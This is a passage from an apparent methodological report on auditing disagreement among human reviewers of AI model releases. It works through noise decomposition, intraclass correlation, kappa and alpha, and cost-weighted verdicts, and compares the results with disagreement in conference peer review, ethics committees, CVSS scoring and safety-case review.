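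System noise is based on the difference between each rating and its case average. In case 1 the differences are 10, 5, −5 and −10. Their squares average 62.5, which is the variance. The other four cases have variances of 87.5, 137.5, 87.5 and 37.5. The five variances average 82.5, and the square root of that average is the system noise, about 9.1 points.

Level noise measures how much the reviewers' averages differ. A's average is 10 points above the overall average of 68, D's is 10 points below it, and B's and C's match it. The squares of these four differences average 50, and level noise is the square root of that, 7.1 points.

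Pattern noise is whatever remains after allowing for the case and for the reviewer's usual strictness:

Pattern error = rating − case average − (reviewer average − overall average)

A's rating of 90 for case 3 is 20 points above the case average. A is usually 10 points more generous than the panel, so the other 10 points are pattern error.

| Pattern error | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
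| Case 2 | −5 | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| Case 3 | 10 | −10 | −5 | 5 |
| Case 4 | −5 | 10 | 0 | −5 |
| Case 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 5 |

Every row and every column adds up to zero, a property that Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes from *Noise* and that also helps to catch arithmetic mistakes. The squares of the 20 errors average 32.5, so pattern noise is 5.7 points. The variances add up:

System noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

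82.5 = 50 + 32.5

B contributes more pattern noise than any other reviewer, being 10 points harsher than expected on case 3 and 10 points more generous on case 4. Someone who compared only the averages might miss this, because B's average is the same as the panel's.

These figures describe the scatter among four reviewers. An auditor usually wants to know the scatter among everyone who might have done the review, and the figures are a little low for that because the averages come from the same few ratings as the distances. Statisticians correct for this by dividing by a smaller number. For the pattern errors, they divide by (5 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 12 instead of 20, which raises the variance to 54.2. For the reviewers' averages, they divide by 3 instead of 4, which gives 66.7. But each average covers only five cases, so this variance still includes a fifth of the pattern variance, or 10.8. Subtracting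 that leaves 55.8.

| | Variance among these four | Noise | Estimated variance in the wider pool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50 | 7.1 | 55.8 | 7.5 |
| Pattern | 32.5 | 5.7 | 54.2 | 7.4 |
| System | 82.5 | 9.1 | 110 | 10.5 |

An audit report should state which version it uses. In a panel this small, the choice changes pattern noise by almost a third.

### Occasion noise and lasting differences of opinion

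Because each reviewer rated each case only once, the pattern errors mix lasting differences between reviewers with occasion noise:

Pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Some occasion noise may also be counted as level noise. A reviewer who is tired for the whole half-day session could be harsher on every case, which would look like a strict standard.

A second round of ratings can separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. Suppose the reviewers rate case 4 again after six weeks and give it 70, 60, 60 and 50. The changes are 5, −10, 0 and 5, and their squares average 37.5. Both rounds contain occasion noise, so the auditor halves this figure to get a variance of 18.75, or an occasion noise of 4.3 points. Subtracting 18.75 from the wider-pool pattern variance of 54.2 leaves 35.4, so stable pattern noise is about 6 points. These are rough estimates, but a developer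 would want to know that B passed case 4 the first time and failed it the second.

Inconsistent reviewers cannot agree closely even if they share the same principles. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, give an approximate formula for this:

Correlation between two reviewers ≈ G × R₁ × R₂

G measures how similar the reviewers' policies are, where a policy is the weight a reviewer gives to each fact. R₁ and R₂ measure how consistently each reviewer follows their own policy. In one study of insurance agency managers who judged job applicants, the most consistent manager had an R of 0.70. If two managers were that consistent and had identical policies, their judgments would have a correlation of only about 0.49.

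Doherty and colleagues also object to calling all stable pattern differences noise. In their view, these differences often come from people's goals, training and experience, and reflect honest differences of opinion that colleagues should examine. The same objection applies to release reviews. If C consistently gives more weight to monitoring than B does, the developer has to decide which of them is applying its standard, because it can't work that out from the calculation.

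An auditor can estimate a reviewer's policy by fitting an equation that predicts the reviewer's ratings from the facts of each case. One team did this for US federal investigators who set fines for trucking companies. The investigators saw how much their fines differed and how differently they had weighted facts such as a company's past conduct, and then agreed on a common model. The method needs many cases. Most of the studies that Doherty and colleagues describe used between 25 and 200, so an audit with eight long files would have to rely on the reasons reviewers give.

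### The intraclass correlation

Nine points of noise would matter much more if the cases were 5 points apart than if they were 50 points apart. The intraclass correlation (ICC) accounts for this by comparing the differences between cases with the total variation. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the sum of that variance and the unwanted variance.

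In the example, the variance of interest is the variance between cases. The five case averages have a variance of 182.5 (dividing by 4), but 13.5 of this is pattern noise that has not averaged out over four ratings. That leaves 169.0, and with the wider-pool figures for noise:

ICC(2,1) = case variance / (case variance + level variance + pattern variance)

ICC(2,1) = 169.0 / (169.0 + 55.8 + 54.2) ≈ 0.61

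About 61 per cent of the variation in ratings therefore reflects differences between the cases. Liljequist and colleagues write that people often regard values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good and that values below 0.5 are poor, but that the standard should depend on the use.

Another version of the ICC, ICC(3,1), leaves out the level variance, so a reviewer who is always 10 points stricter does not lower it. Here it is 169.0 / (169.0 + 54.2), or 0.76. A third version, ICC(1,1), assumes that reviewers do not differ in strictness, and comes to 0.58. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* follows the usual advice, which is to choose ICC(2,1) if the raters are a sample from a larger pool and ICC(3,1) if they are the only raters of interest. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three. If the three values are nearly equal, raters do not differ much in strictness,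 while a gap like the one here between ICC(2,1) at 0.61 and ICC(3,1) at 0.76 is a sign of level noise (which they call bias). ICC(2,1) is more relevant for a sign-off with a fixed pass mark, because a strict reviewer will fail models that a lenient one passes even if both rank the models identically.

The choice of cases can change the ICC more than the reviewers do. If the auditor drops the clear pass and the clear failure and keeps cases 2, 3 and 4, system noise among the four reviewers rises only slightly, from 9.1 to 10.2, but ICC(2,1) falls from 0.61 to 0.21, mainly because the remaining cases are more alike. Two developers could therefore report very different ICCs just because one used easier cases.

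An ICC estimate can even fall below zero, as it did in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), where experts rated the overall quality of research plans written by AI. The paper lists several possible reasons, including a poor rating form, too little training for the raters, and too little difference between the plans. An auditor should report the noise in points next to the ICC so that readers can tell whether a low ICC comes from noisy reviewers or from similar cases.

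Averaging several reviewers' ratings gives a more reliable result. The ICC rises to 0.86 for the average of all four. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain, from 0.57 for one rater to 0.73 for the average of two. These figures measure how repeatable the ratings are, not how accurate they are.

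### Opposite verdicts

A developer acts on verdicts, so the auditor should also count how often two reviewers fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. Four reviewers form six pairs, which makes 30 comparisons over five cases. In case 2 only D fails the model, and in cases 3 and 4 only one reviewer passes it. Each of these three cases produces three opposite pairs, so reviewers disagree on the verdict in 9 of the 30 comparisons, or 30 per cent. Within those three cases alone, the rate is 50 per cent.

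The size of a disagreement does not reliably show whether it changes the outcome. In case 1 the highest and lowest ratings are 20 points apart and everyone passes the model, while in case 4 a gap of 5 points puts A and B on opposite sides of the pass mark. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of AI models as judges, gives a real example. In one analysis, the combination of judging method and surrounding software explained 0.0 per cent of the variance in average odds but clearly affected which individual verdicts flipped.

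Correcting for strictness would also remove only a minority of the opposite verdicts, even though level noise makes up 61 per cent of the system variance. If a developer took 10 points off A's ratings and added 10 to D's, opposite verdicts would fall from 30 to 23 per cent. Case 2 would become a unanimous pass, but case 3 would split two against two.

Case 3 also shows that the rule for combining reviewers' opinions can determine the outcome. The average rating is exactly 70, so the model passes if the developer averages the ratings, but it fails by three to one if the reviewers vote. A developer should choose the rule before anyone sees the ratings.

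### If the reviewers talk first

Suppose the same reviewers discuss each case before they rate it, and every rating moves halfway to its case average. Case 3, for example, changes from 90, 60, 65 and 65 to 80, 65, 67.5 and 67.5.

| | Separate ratings | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Pattern noise | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| System noise | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.61 | 0.87 |
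| Opposite verdicts | 30% | 20% |
| Case averages | 85, 75, 70, 60, 50 | 85, 75, 70, 60, 50 |

System noise halves, and the ICC rises from mediocre to good by the usual standards. But the case averages don't change, so the panel as a whole is no more accurate.

Real discussion can move the averages too, so the auditor should collect ratings both before and after it.

### If an outside panel is stricter

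Suppose four outsiders rate the same files, and each rating is 15 points lower than the corresponding insider's. Their noise figures are the same as the insiders' (7.1, 5.7 and 9.1), because subtracting the same number from every rating does not change the differences between ratings. But their case averages are 70, 60, 55, 45 and 35. If each panel decided by its average, the insiders would pass cases 1, 2 and 3, and the outsiders would pass only case 1.

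The auditor should analyse the two panels separately. Pooling all eight reviewers would raise level noise from 7.1 to 10.3, and the auditor would then report a difference between two groups as a difference between individuals.

The gap shows that at least one panel's standard is off, or that the panels are applying different standards, but not which panel is right. Li and colleagues faced a similar problem when four audiologists compared an AI system's consultations with those of human audiologists. One rater, who scored only the Chinese-language consultations, favoured the AI by a much larger margin than the others did. The data could not show whether this rater was unusually severe or, as a native speaker, noticed more.

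Known-answer cases can show which group judged more accurately. If the auditor had planted a serious flaw in case 2, three of the four insiders would have been wrong to pass it, compared with one of the four outsiders. But if independent experts had confirmed in advance that the safeguards in case 2 were sound, three outsiders would have been wrong to fail it, compared with one insider. An audit needs both kinds of case, because a stricter panel will nearly always look better if every known answer is "hold".

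### Kappa and alpha for yes/no verdicts

Some audits collect only verdicts, and then the simplest measure is the percentage of comparisons in which reviewers agree. In the original table it is 70 per cent. This figure is partly luck, since two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two reviewers, corrects for chance agreement:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

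A and B agree on three of the five cases, or 60 per cent. Each passes three cases, so by chance they would both pass a case 36 per cent of the time and both fail it 16 per cent of the time, which gives a chance agreement of 52 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance would produce.

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of reviewers and starts from disagreement instead:

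Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The four reviewers gave 9 passes and 11 failures. Two of these 20 verdicts drawn at random would differ with a probability of 2 × 9 × 11 / (20 × 19), or 0.52. The observed disagreement is 0.30, so alpha is 0.42. After the discussion, alpha would be 0.60.

Alpha can be negative if reviewers disagree more than chance would predict. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of −0.20 on one factor when three psychiatrists rated AI answers to mental health questions. The paper attributes the disagreement to coherent but incompatible clinical approaches.

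Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, note that alpha can be calculated even when ratings are missing, which would help if a reviewer had to skip a case because of a conflict of interest. But it does not separate systematic differences from random ones. For a form with three verdicts, either the version of alpha for ordered categories or weighted kappa would be suitable, because a split between "release" and "hold" should count for more than one between "release" and "release with conditions".

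Kappa can be low when nearly every case passes, even if reviewers rarely disagree. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 cases. Both pass 95, both hold one, and each holds two that the other passes. They agree 96 per cent of the time. But each passes 97 per cent of cases, so they would agree 94.2 per cent of the time by chance, and kappa is only 0.31. If they had both passed 48 cases and both held 48, with the same four disagreements, kappa would be 0.92.

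Geijer and colleagues call this the kappa paradox. One alternative, Gwet's AC1, calculates chance agreement differently and gives 0.96 for the first pair of reviewers. Geijer and colleagues warn that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so an auditor should not describe an AC1 of 0.96 with the labels that researchers use for kappa.

For a safety audit, the low kappa is arguably more useful than the percentage agreement. Five of the 100 models received a hold vote from at least one reviewer, and only one of those five received it from both. A developer that reported only "96 per cent agreement" would hide this. Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting more than one measure. An auditor should also give the raw counts, including how many cases at least one reviewer wanted to hold.

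### How imprecise a small panel is

Another four reviewers from the same pool would have produced different figures. If reviewers' average ratings follow a bell curve, the auditor can calculate a 95 per cent interval for the spread in the whole pool, using a method from HELM's *Interval Estimation for the Variance* (2008). For n reviewers whose averages have a standard deviation of s (dividing by n − 1), the interval runs from:

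s × √((n − 1) / upper value) to s × √((n − 1) / lower value)

The upper and lower values come from a standard table of the chi-squared distribution. For four reviewers they are 9.35 and 0.22, so the interval runs from √(3/9.35) = 0.57 to √(3/0.22) = 3.7 times the estimate.

| Reviewers | Lower end (× estimate) | Upper end (× estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |
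| 30 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

In the example, the reviewers' averages have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 30. The choice of reviewer would hardly matter at the low end of that range but would decide most cases at the high end. Using ten reviewers would narrow the range a great deal, which is the main statistical argument for a panel of that size.

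Adding cases makes the estimate of pattern noise more precise but improves the estimate of level noise much less. In the example, the pattern noise estimate rests on 12 independent pieces of information, and its interval runs from about 5 to 12 points. With ten reviewers and eight cases, it would rest on 63, while the level noise estimate would rest on only nine. For the ICC, Geijer and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 30 varied observations and three raters, so an ICC from five or eight cases is only a rough indication.

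If A, B, C and D are the only people who ever sign off models at the company, their differences in strictness are not a sample from a wider pool of reviewers. The main uncertainty is then whether the five cases resemble the company's real work.

Safety ratings may not follow a bell curve, for instance if most of them bunch near the top of the scale. Fang, Hutson and Yu (2025), in *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement*, simulated how this affects a common test of whether the ICC is above zero. The test is designed to wrongly detect agreement only 5 per cent of the time. On one type of data with many extreme values, it did so in 12 per cent of samples of ten cases and 20 per cent of samples of 200, so collecting more data made the error more common. Their own test, which shuffles one rater's scores many times to see what chance would produce,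 stayed close to 5 per cent. So far it works only for two raters.

The row-and-column arithmetic also requires every reviewer to rate every case. If some ratings are missing, the auditor can fit a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of cases and reviewers together. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, used one on a database of scientific paper ratings in which each judge had rated only a small fraction of the papers. They first estimated each judge's overall severity, then allowed the weight given to features such as novelty to vary between judges. Much of what had looked like random variation turned out to be consistent differences in these weights. As a check, they shuffled the features between papers, and the apparent differences in weighting almost vanished.

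### When a wrong release costs more than a wrong delay

Squared error gives equal weight to ratings that are too high and too low by the same amount. Suppose the correct rating for a model is 60, and one reviewer gives it 50 while another gives it 70. Both are 10 points out, so both have a squared error of 100. But the first reviewer correctly holds the model, while the second releases a model that should have failed.

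If the auditor knows the right verdicts, a simple alternative is to count each type of mistake and multiply it by its cost:

Total cost = wrong releases × cost of a wrong release + wrong delays × cost of a wrong delay

Suppose cases 1 and 2 should pass, the other three should fail, and a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a wrong delay. The table applies these assumptions to the panels above and adds a panel in which the insiders talk until everyone gives the case average.

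| Panel | System noise | Wrong releases | Wrong delays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders, separate ratings | 9.1 | 2 | 1 | 41 |
| Insiders, halfway to the average | 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Insiders, complete agreement | 0 | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| Outsiders | 9.1 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

The outsiders make six mistakes and the insiders who rated separately make three, but the outsiders' mistakes do less harm in total. This would remain true as long as a wrong release was more than four times as harmful as a wrong delay.

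Reducing noise first lowers the insiders' cost and then raises it. When each rating moves halfway to its case's average, B no longer passes case 4, which removes one wrong release. With complete agreement, all four reviewers rate case 3 at 70 and pass it, although three of them originally failed it. The example is extreme because that average falls exactly on the pass mark. With an average of 69, all four would have held the model.

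The cost ratio also determines how sure a reviewer should be that a model is safe before approving its release. If a wrong release is r times as bad as a wrong delay, releasing is better in expectation only when the probability that the model is unsafe is below 1 / (1 + r). This limit is about 4.8 per cent for a ratio of 20, and 20 per cent for a ratio of 4. Two reviewers who both put the probability at 10 per cent would therefore reach opposite verdicts if one used a ratio of 20 and the other a ratio of 4. To avoid this, the developer should choose one ratio and tell the reviewers before they start.

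Nobody can measure the harm of a catastrophe precisely, so any single ratio will be open to dispute. The auditor can instead report the ratio at which the conclusion changes, which is 4 in the comparison between insiders and outsiders. People who disagree about whether the true ratio is 20 or 1,000 can still agree on which panel did better.

It is better to score the probability estimates with ordinary squared error, which gives reviewers a reason to report their honest best guess, and to weigh the consequences of mistakes only when scoring the verdicts. If an auditor also weighted the scoring of the estimates, for example by counting an error 20 times when a reviewer underestimates the danger, the error equation would no longer hold, and reviewers who knew the rule would have a reason to exaggerate their estimates.

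## How much disagreement comparable expert reviews have found

No AI developer has published a figure for how often its release reviewers disagree. If an audit found that two reviewers reached opposite verdicts on 30 per cent of cases, the best comparison would be with other fields in which experts read a written file and decide whether something may proceed. Researchers have measured disagreement in several of these fields, and it was usually large.

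### Two committees for the same conference paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the organisers chose 170 of 1,678 papers. They split the reviewers into two groups at random, but divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, by hand so that both groups had the necessary expertise (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021. Each committee usually had at least three reviewers and two levels of chair, and did not know that another committee had the same paper.

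In 2021 the committees made opposite decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. In 2014 they did so on 43 of 166, or 26 per cent. Both committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Two committees accepting papers at random at the 2021 rate would have disagreed on 35 per cent. In 2021 both committees accepted only 99 of the same papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

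Many of these papers were borderline. Excluding disagreements over papers that a chair had marked as able to go either way lowers the 2021 rate to 16 per cent. The organisers later showed chairs the other committee's reviews and received comments on 99 of the disputed papers. In 48 per cent of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45 per cent, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7 per cent, the chair thought the other committee had been right.

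Some of the more serious disagreements arose when one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they considered a flaw fatal, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. A developer that holds only one release meeting would not find out whether a second group would have unanimously reached the opposite decision.

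The committees agreed even less about which papers needed an extra ethics review. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three were on both lists. Deciding whether a model needs a full safety review is a similar task, since reviewers have to pick out a few problem cases from many ordinary ones.

Discussion within each committee did little to increase agreement between the committees. The correlation between their average scores rose from 0.575 to 0.586 after members had read the authors' replies and talked. The experiment may slightly exaggerate the disagreement, because some authors replied only to the committee that had given them better scores.

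### Ratings of research and statistical analyses

Ward and colleagues describe their study of biomedical research ratings as a kind of noise audit. Their data come from H1 Connect, a website where invited experts recommend published journal papers and rate them good, very good or exceptional. The study covers 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts gave to 193,128 papers.

In the simplest analysis, differences in how generous judges were on average explained 26 per cent of the variation in ratings, and differences between the papers explained 18 per cent. When the analysis also included differences in how judges weighed a paper's features, judges accounted for 61 per cent of the variation, and the papers and their journals for 7 per cent. The authors' gender and the countries of authors and judges explained less than 1 per cent.

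Unlike in a true noise audit, most papers in the study had only one judge. Judges also chose which papers to rate, so someone who wrote only about outstanding work would look generous. Ward and colleagues found a similar overall split when they kept only papers with at least two judges, although judges' average generosity mattered less. That check does not remove the effect of judges choosing which papers to rate. Every paper was also good enough for an expert to recommend, so differences in quality could explain less of the variation in ratings.

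Experts can disagree just as much about whether a piece of work contains a serious mistake. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level statistical training read summaries of 40 data analyses, with three reviewers for each, and judged whether each analysis had a major methodological error. On average they passed 69 per cent. Their agreement on Gwet's AC1 was 0.30, which means two reviewers of the same analysis gave opposite answers roughly 40 per cent of the time. If they had passed 69 per cent at random, they would have disagreed about 43 per cent of the time, so their agreement was little better than chance.

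### Ethics committees given the same trial

Research ethics committees do something closer to release review, because they read a plan, decide whether it may go ahead, and can demand changes first. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent 12 UK committees the same application for a trial to compare two common ways of feeding premature babies during blood transfusions. Each committee's members did not know about the other committees.

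Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it. All three objected to enrolling babies unless their parents opted out. One wrote that opt-out consent "is not a concept that the Committee recognises". The researchers had defended opt-out consent to every committee that questioned it, so the committees disagreed mainly over a principle. Release reviewers could similarly disagree over whether a low risk from other developers' models excuses a risk from their own.

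The 12 committees may not be typical. The Health Research Authority, which oversees them, invited 88 committees to take part in an unannounced test of consistency, and 61 declined without giving a reason.

The Authority also runs open exercises, in which committees know that others are reviewing the same study. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two of these. For a trial of Chinese herbal medicine, nine committees gave a provisional opinion, which asks for changes or more information, and six rejected the study. For a trial of sleeping boxes for newborns, 15 gave a provisional opinion and five rejected it. Some committees might have decided differently if they had been able to question the researchers.

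The committees varied even more in the issues they raised. In the herbal medicine exercise, Trace and Kolstoe counted 130 different issues, only eight of which came up in more than half the committees. On average, 23 per cent of the issues a committee raised were among those eight. The equivalent figures were 35 per cent for the sleeping boxes and 32 per cent for the feeding trial. The changes researchers had to make therefore depended heavily on which committee reviewed their study. An auditor of release decisions should expect something similar and compare the conditions reviewers attach as well as their verdicts.

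Written guidance does not necessarily prevent disagreement. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes a study of sepsis genetics that needed approval in many places. Italy and Israel had national guidance, but local institutions interpreted it differently, and only some of the centres willing to take part received approval.

### Two reviewers of the same safety argument

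Safety cases from other industries are the documents most like an AI safety case, but there is little evidence on how consistently people review them. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, two members of the team separately searched three real safety arguments for faulty reasoning. Two of the arguments concerned European air traffic, and the third a radioactive waste store in Switzerland.

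| Safety argument | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Distinct flaws | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste store | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Air traffic control across Europe | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The reviewers later agreed that one of the three supposed flaws in the waste argument was sound reasoning, so only two remain. Across all three arguments, only 8 of the 45 flaws had been found by both reviewers.

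In the first argument, one faulty inference appeared many times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. This does not explain the low overlap, because even if the repeated inference counts as a single flaw, it was the only one of about 15 that both reviewers found. Each reviewer also found two examples of unclear language, but they had none in common.

Still, both reviewers found the waste argument the most convincing of the three. Two release reviewers could likewise agree on which model has the strongest case but notice different problems in it.

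Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find more flaws, not to measure consistency. The reviewers were not specialists in air traffic or nuclear waste, and they did not decide whether the systems should go ahead. The study therefore shows how easily one reader can miss what another finds, but not how often reviewers reach opposite verdicts.

In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), one interviewee thought the best check was a big open discussion between the people who wrote the case and several reviewers, while another was uncomfortable with how much the field trusts peer review. Greenwell's pair read alone first and then compared notes. If they had started with a discussion, some of the 37 flaws that only one of them found might never have come up.

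### Scores for software vulnerabilities

Security analysts use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate weaknesses in software. They answer eight questions, and a formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10 and one of five severity levels, from "none" to "critical". Companies use these ratings to help decide which weaknesses to fix first. Rating a weakness resembles judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, although the rating is not permission to proceed.

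Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score four weaknesses each. Users had to judge, among other things, whether an attack could affect parts of a system beyond the vulnerable component. For each of the five weaknesses on which the researchers examined this question, about 60 per cent of participants said no and 40 per cent said yes. The researchers had picked questions that experts found difficult, so CVSS users probably agree more on the rest of the form.

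People who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate, but those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30 per cent of participants had never read those documents. One participant admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to get the low score that seemed right. A release reviewer could likewise decide on a verdict first and then choose a rating to match.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same weaknesses again, mixed with two new ones. Sixty-eight per cent of them gave at least one of the repeated weaknesses a different severity level. Of the 118 repeated scores, 51 (43 per cent) changed.

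| Weakness | People | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code stored on a website | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection for browser cookies | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Scores rose 27 times and fell 24 times, so the participants had not simply become stricter. Most of the change looks like occasion noise. The 43 per cent figure is probably higher than it would be for everyday scoring, because the researchers deliberately reused weaknesses that had divided people the first time, and a small change in a score near a boundary can move it to another level.

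Scores can differ for reasons other than noise. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines why organisations publish different scores for the same weakness. Some organisations know more about the weakness than others, and one entry may describe several possible attacks, so two different scores can both be correct. An audit that gives everyone the same file avoids the first problem, but if the file describes several ways a model could cause harm, reviewers may still be scoring different ones.

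*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) found much closer agreement. Eight people rated 25 threats to a system through which AI agents make payments. After practising on two examples, they answered 21 questions about each threat they rated, and a formula turned their answers into a severity band. Pairs of raters got the same band for a threat 92 per cent of the time. The practice and the detailed questions may have improved agreement, but the threats may also have been easier to classify. If most belonged in one band, even careless raters would often have agreed.

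### Which figures can be compared

The most useful common measure is how often two verdicts on the same case differ. For the ethics committees, this is the share of pairs that disagreed, which on the feeding trial was 27 of 66, or 41 per cent. The last column shows how often two verdicts would differ if reviewers gave them at random but kept the same overall pass rate.

| Review | Judges and cases | Main result | Verdicts that differ | If random |
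|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | Two committees, 166 papers | 43 opposite decisions | 26% | 38% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Two committees, 882 papers | 203 opposite decisions | 23% | 35% |
| Errors in data analyses | Three reviewers for each of 40 analyses | AC1 of 0.30 | About 40% | 43% |
| Ethics: feeding trial | 12 committees, one study | 9 approved, 3 rejected | 41% | One case only |
| Ethics: herbal medicine | 15 committees, one study | 9 provisional, 6 rejected | 51% | One case only |
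| Ethics: sleeping boxes | 20 committees, one study | 15 provisional, 5 rejected | 39% | One case only |
| CVSS: one difficult question | 97 or 99 people for each of five weaknesses | About 60 to 40 each time | About 48% | 48% |
| CVSS: same person again | 59 people, 118 repeated scores | 51 changed severity | 43% | Not available |
| Threats to a payment system | Eight raters, 25 threats | Same band 92% of the time | 8% | Not available |
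| Research ratings | 12,649 judges, 193,128 papers | Papers explain 18% of variation, judges 26% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Safety arguments | Two reviewers, three arguments | Both found 8 of 45 flaws | Not applicable | Not applicable |

An audit result of 30 per cent disagreement would fall between the NeurIPS and ethics committee results. Whether that is high depends on how often the reviewers approve. If they approve half of the cases, random verdicts would differ 50 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent would be somewhat better than NeurIPS relative to chance. If they approve 80 per cent, random verdicts would differ only 32 per cent of the time, so the reviewers would be agreeing barely more often than by chance.

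NeurIPS took a random sample of its ordinary submissions, while each ethics comparison used one study that raised difficult questions. The NeurIPS rates are therefore the better comparison for disagreement across a developer's normal workload, and the ethics rates for disagreement on borderline cases. Neither matches an audit that deliberately mixes easy and difficult cases.

A NeurIPS decision also came from a whole committee, whereas a noise audit usually records individual verdicts. Individual reviewers would probably have disagreed more, since a correlation of 0.575 between the averages of three-person groups implies a correlation of about 0.3 between two individuals. A developer that wanted a direct comparison would need to give the same cases to two complete panels.

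The 18 per cent from the research ratings is roughly equivalent to an ICC of 0.18. An auditor could compare it with the ICC for single ratings in a release audit, but not with a 23 per cent rate of opposite decisions. Even the comparison between ICCs would be unfair if the audit included obvious passes and failures, because H1 Connect contains only papers that someone thought worth recommending.

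The insurance underwriters' median difference of 55 per cent cannot be converted into a rate of opposite verdicts. The overlap in the flaws reviewers found can be compared only with a similar count from a release audit, such as how many of the problems were named by both reviewers.

### How close these fields are to release review

No study has given the same test to release reviewers and any of these groups, so the directions suggested below are inferences from how their work differs.

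Ethics committees that block a trial get as little feedback as release reviewers who hold back a model. Conference reviewers get slightly better feedback, since more than a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other good venues. Security analysts can see whether attackers exploit a weakness, but this does not directly test their CVSS scores, which measure severity rather than the likelihood of an attack. Poor feedback probably increases disagreement among release reviewers, because nothing corrects someone who is unusually strict or lenient. It could also leave a mistake they all share uncorrected for years.

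Among the comparable reviews, CVSS scoring of software vulnerabilities has the most detailed rules, with worked examples and official answers. Conference reviewers and ethics committees have forms and guidance but more freedom in how to weigh what they find. AI release review seems closer to their work than to CVSS scoring. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to write their own definition. Vague standards probably cause more disagreement than a fixed scoring form would. The effect should be smaller for questions with a clear test, such as whether a model's score is above a set threshold.

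Higher stakes could either reduce or increase disagreement between reviewers. A wrong decision at NeurIPS can deny a researcher a publication, and a wrong decision by an ethics committee can harm patients. Mistakes about air traffic, nuclear waste or a powerful AI model could harm far more people. Higher stakes usually justify more time. CVSS users typically spend five minutes on a score, and an ethics committee allows about 45 minutes for a study, while release reviewers can ask for more tests. The extra care probably reduces careless errors and occasion noise. But how each reviewer weighs a dangerous release against an unnecessary delay also matters more when the stakes are high, which could increase disagreement over verdicts.

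**Dependence on the applicant.** NeurIPS reviewers do not know who wrote a paper, and ethics committees are independent of the researchers who apply to them. For safety cases in other industries, *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes two reviews, one by the organisation that developed the system and one by a certification authority that decides whether to accept the case. An AI developer's own staff usually do both reviews. Many CVSS users also score weaknesses for their own employer, but they work for different organisations, so they do not all share one company's interests.

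This last difference probably lowers the disagreement that an audit would measure inside an AI developer, because colleagues are more likely to make the same errors. The form of a safety case may lower it further, because it argues for one conclusion, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider confirmation bias a credible criticism of the method. If a developer's reviewers disagreed on only 10 per cent of cases, that would therefore not show that they were better than NeurIPS reviewers. A rate of 40 per cent would be more informative, because the reviewers would have disagreed that often despite what they have in common.

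## Where reviewers of the same AI safety evidence have disagreed

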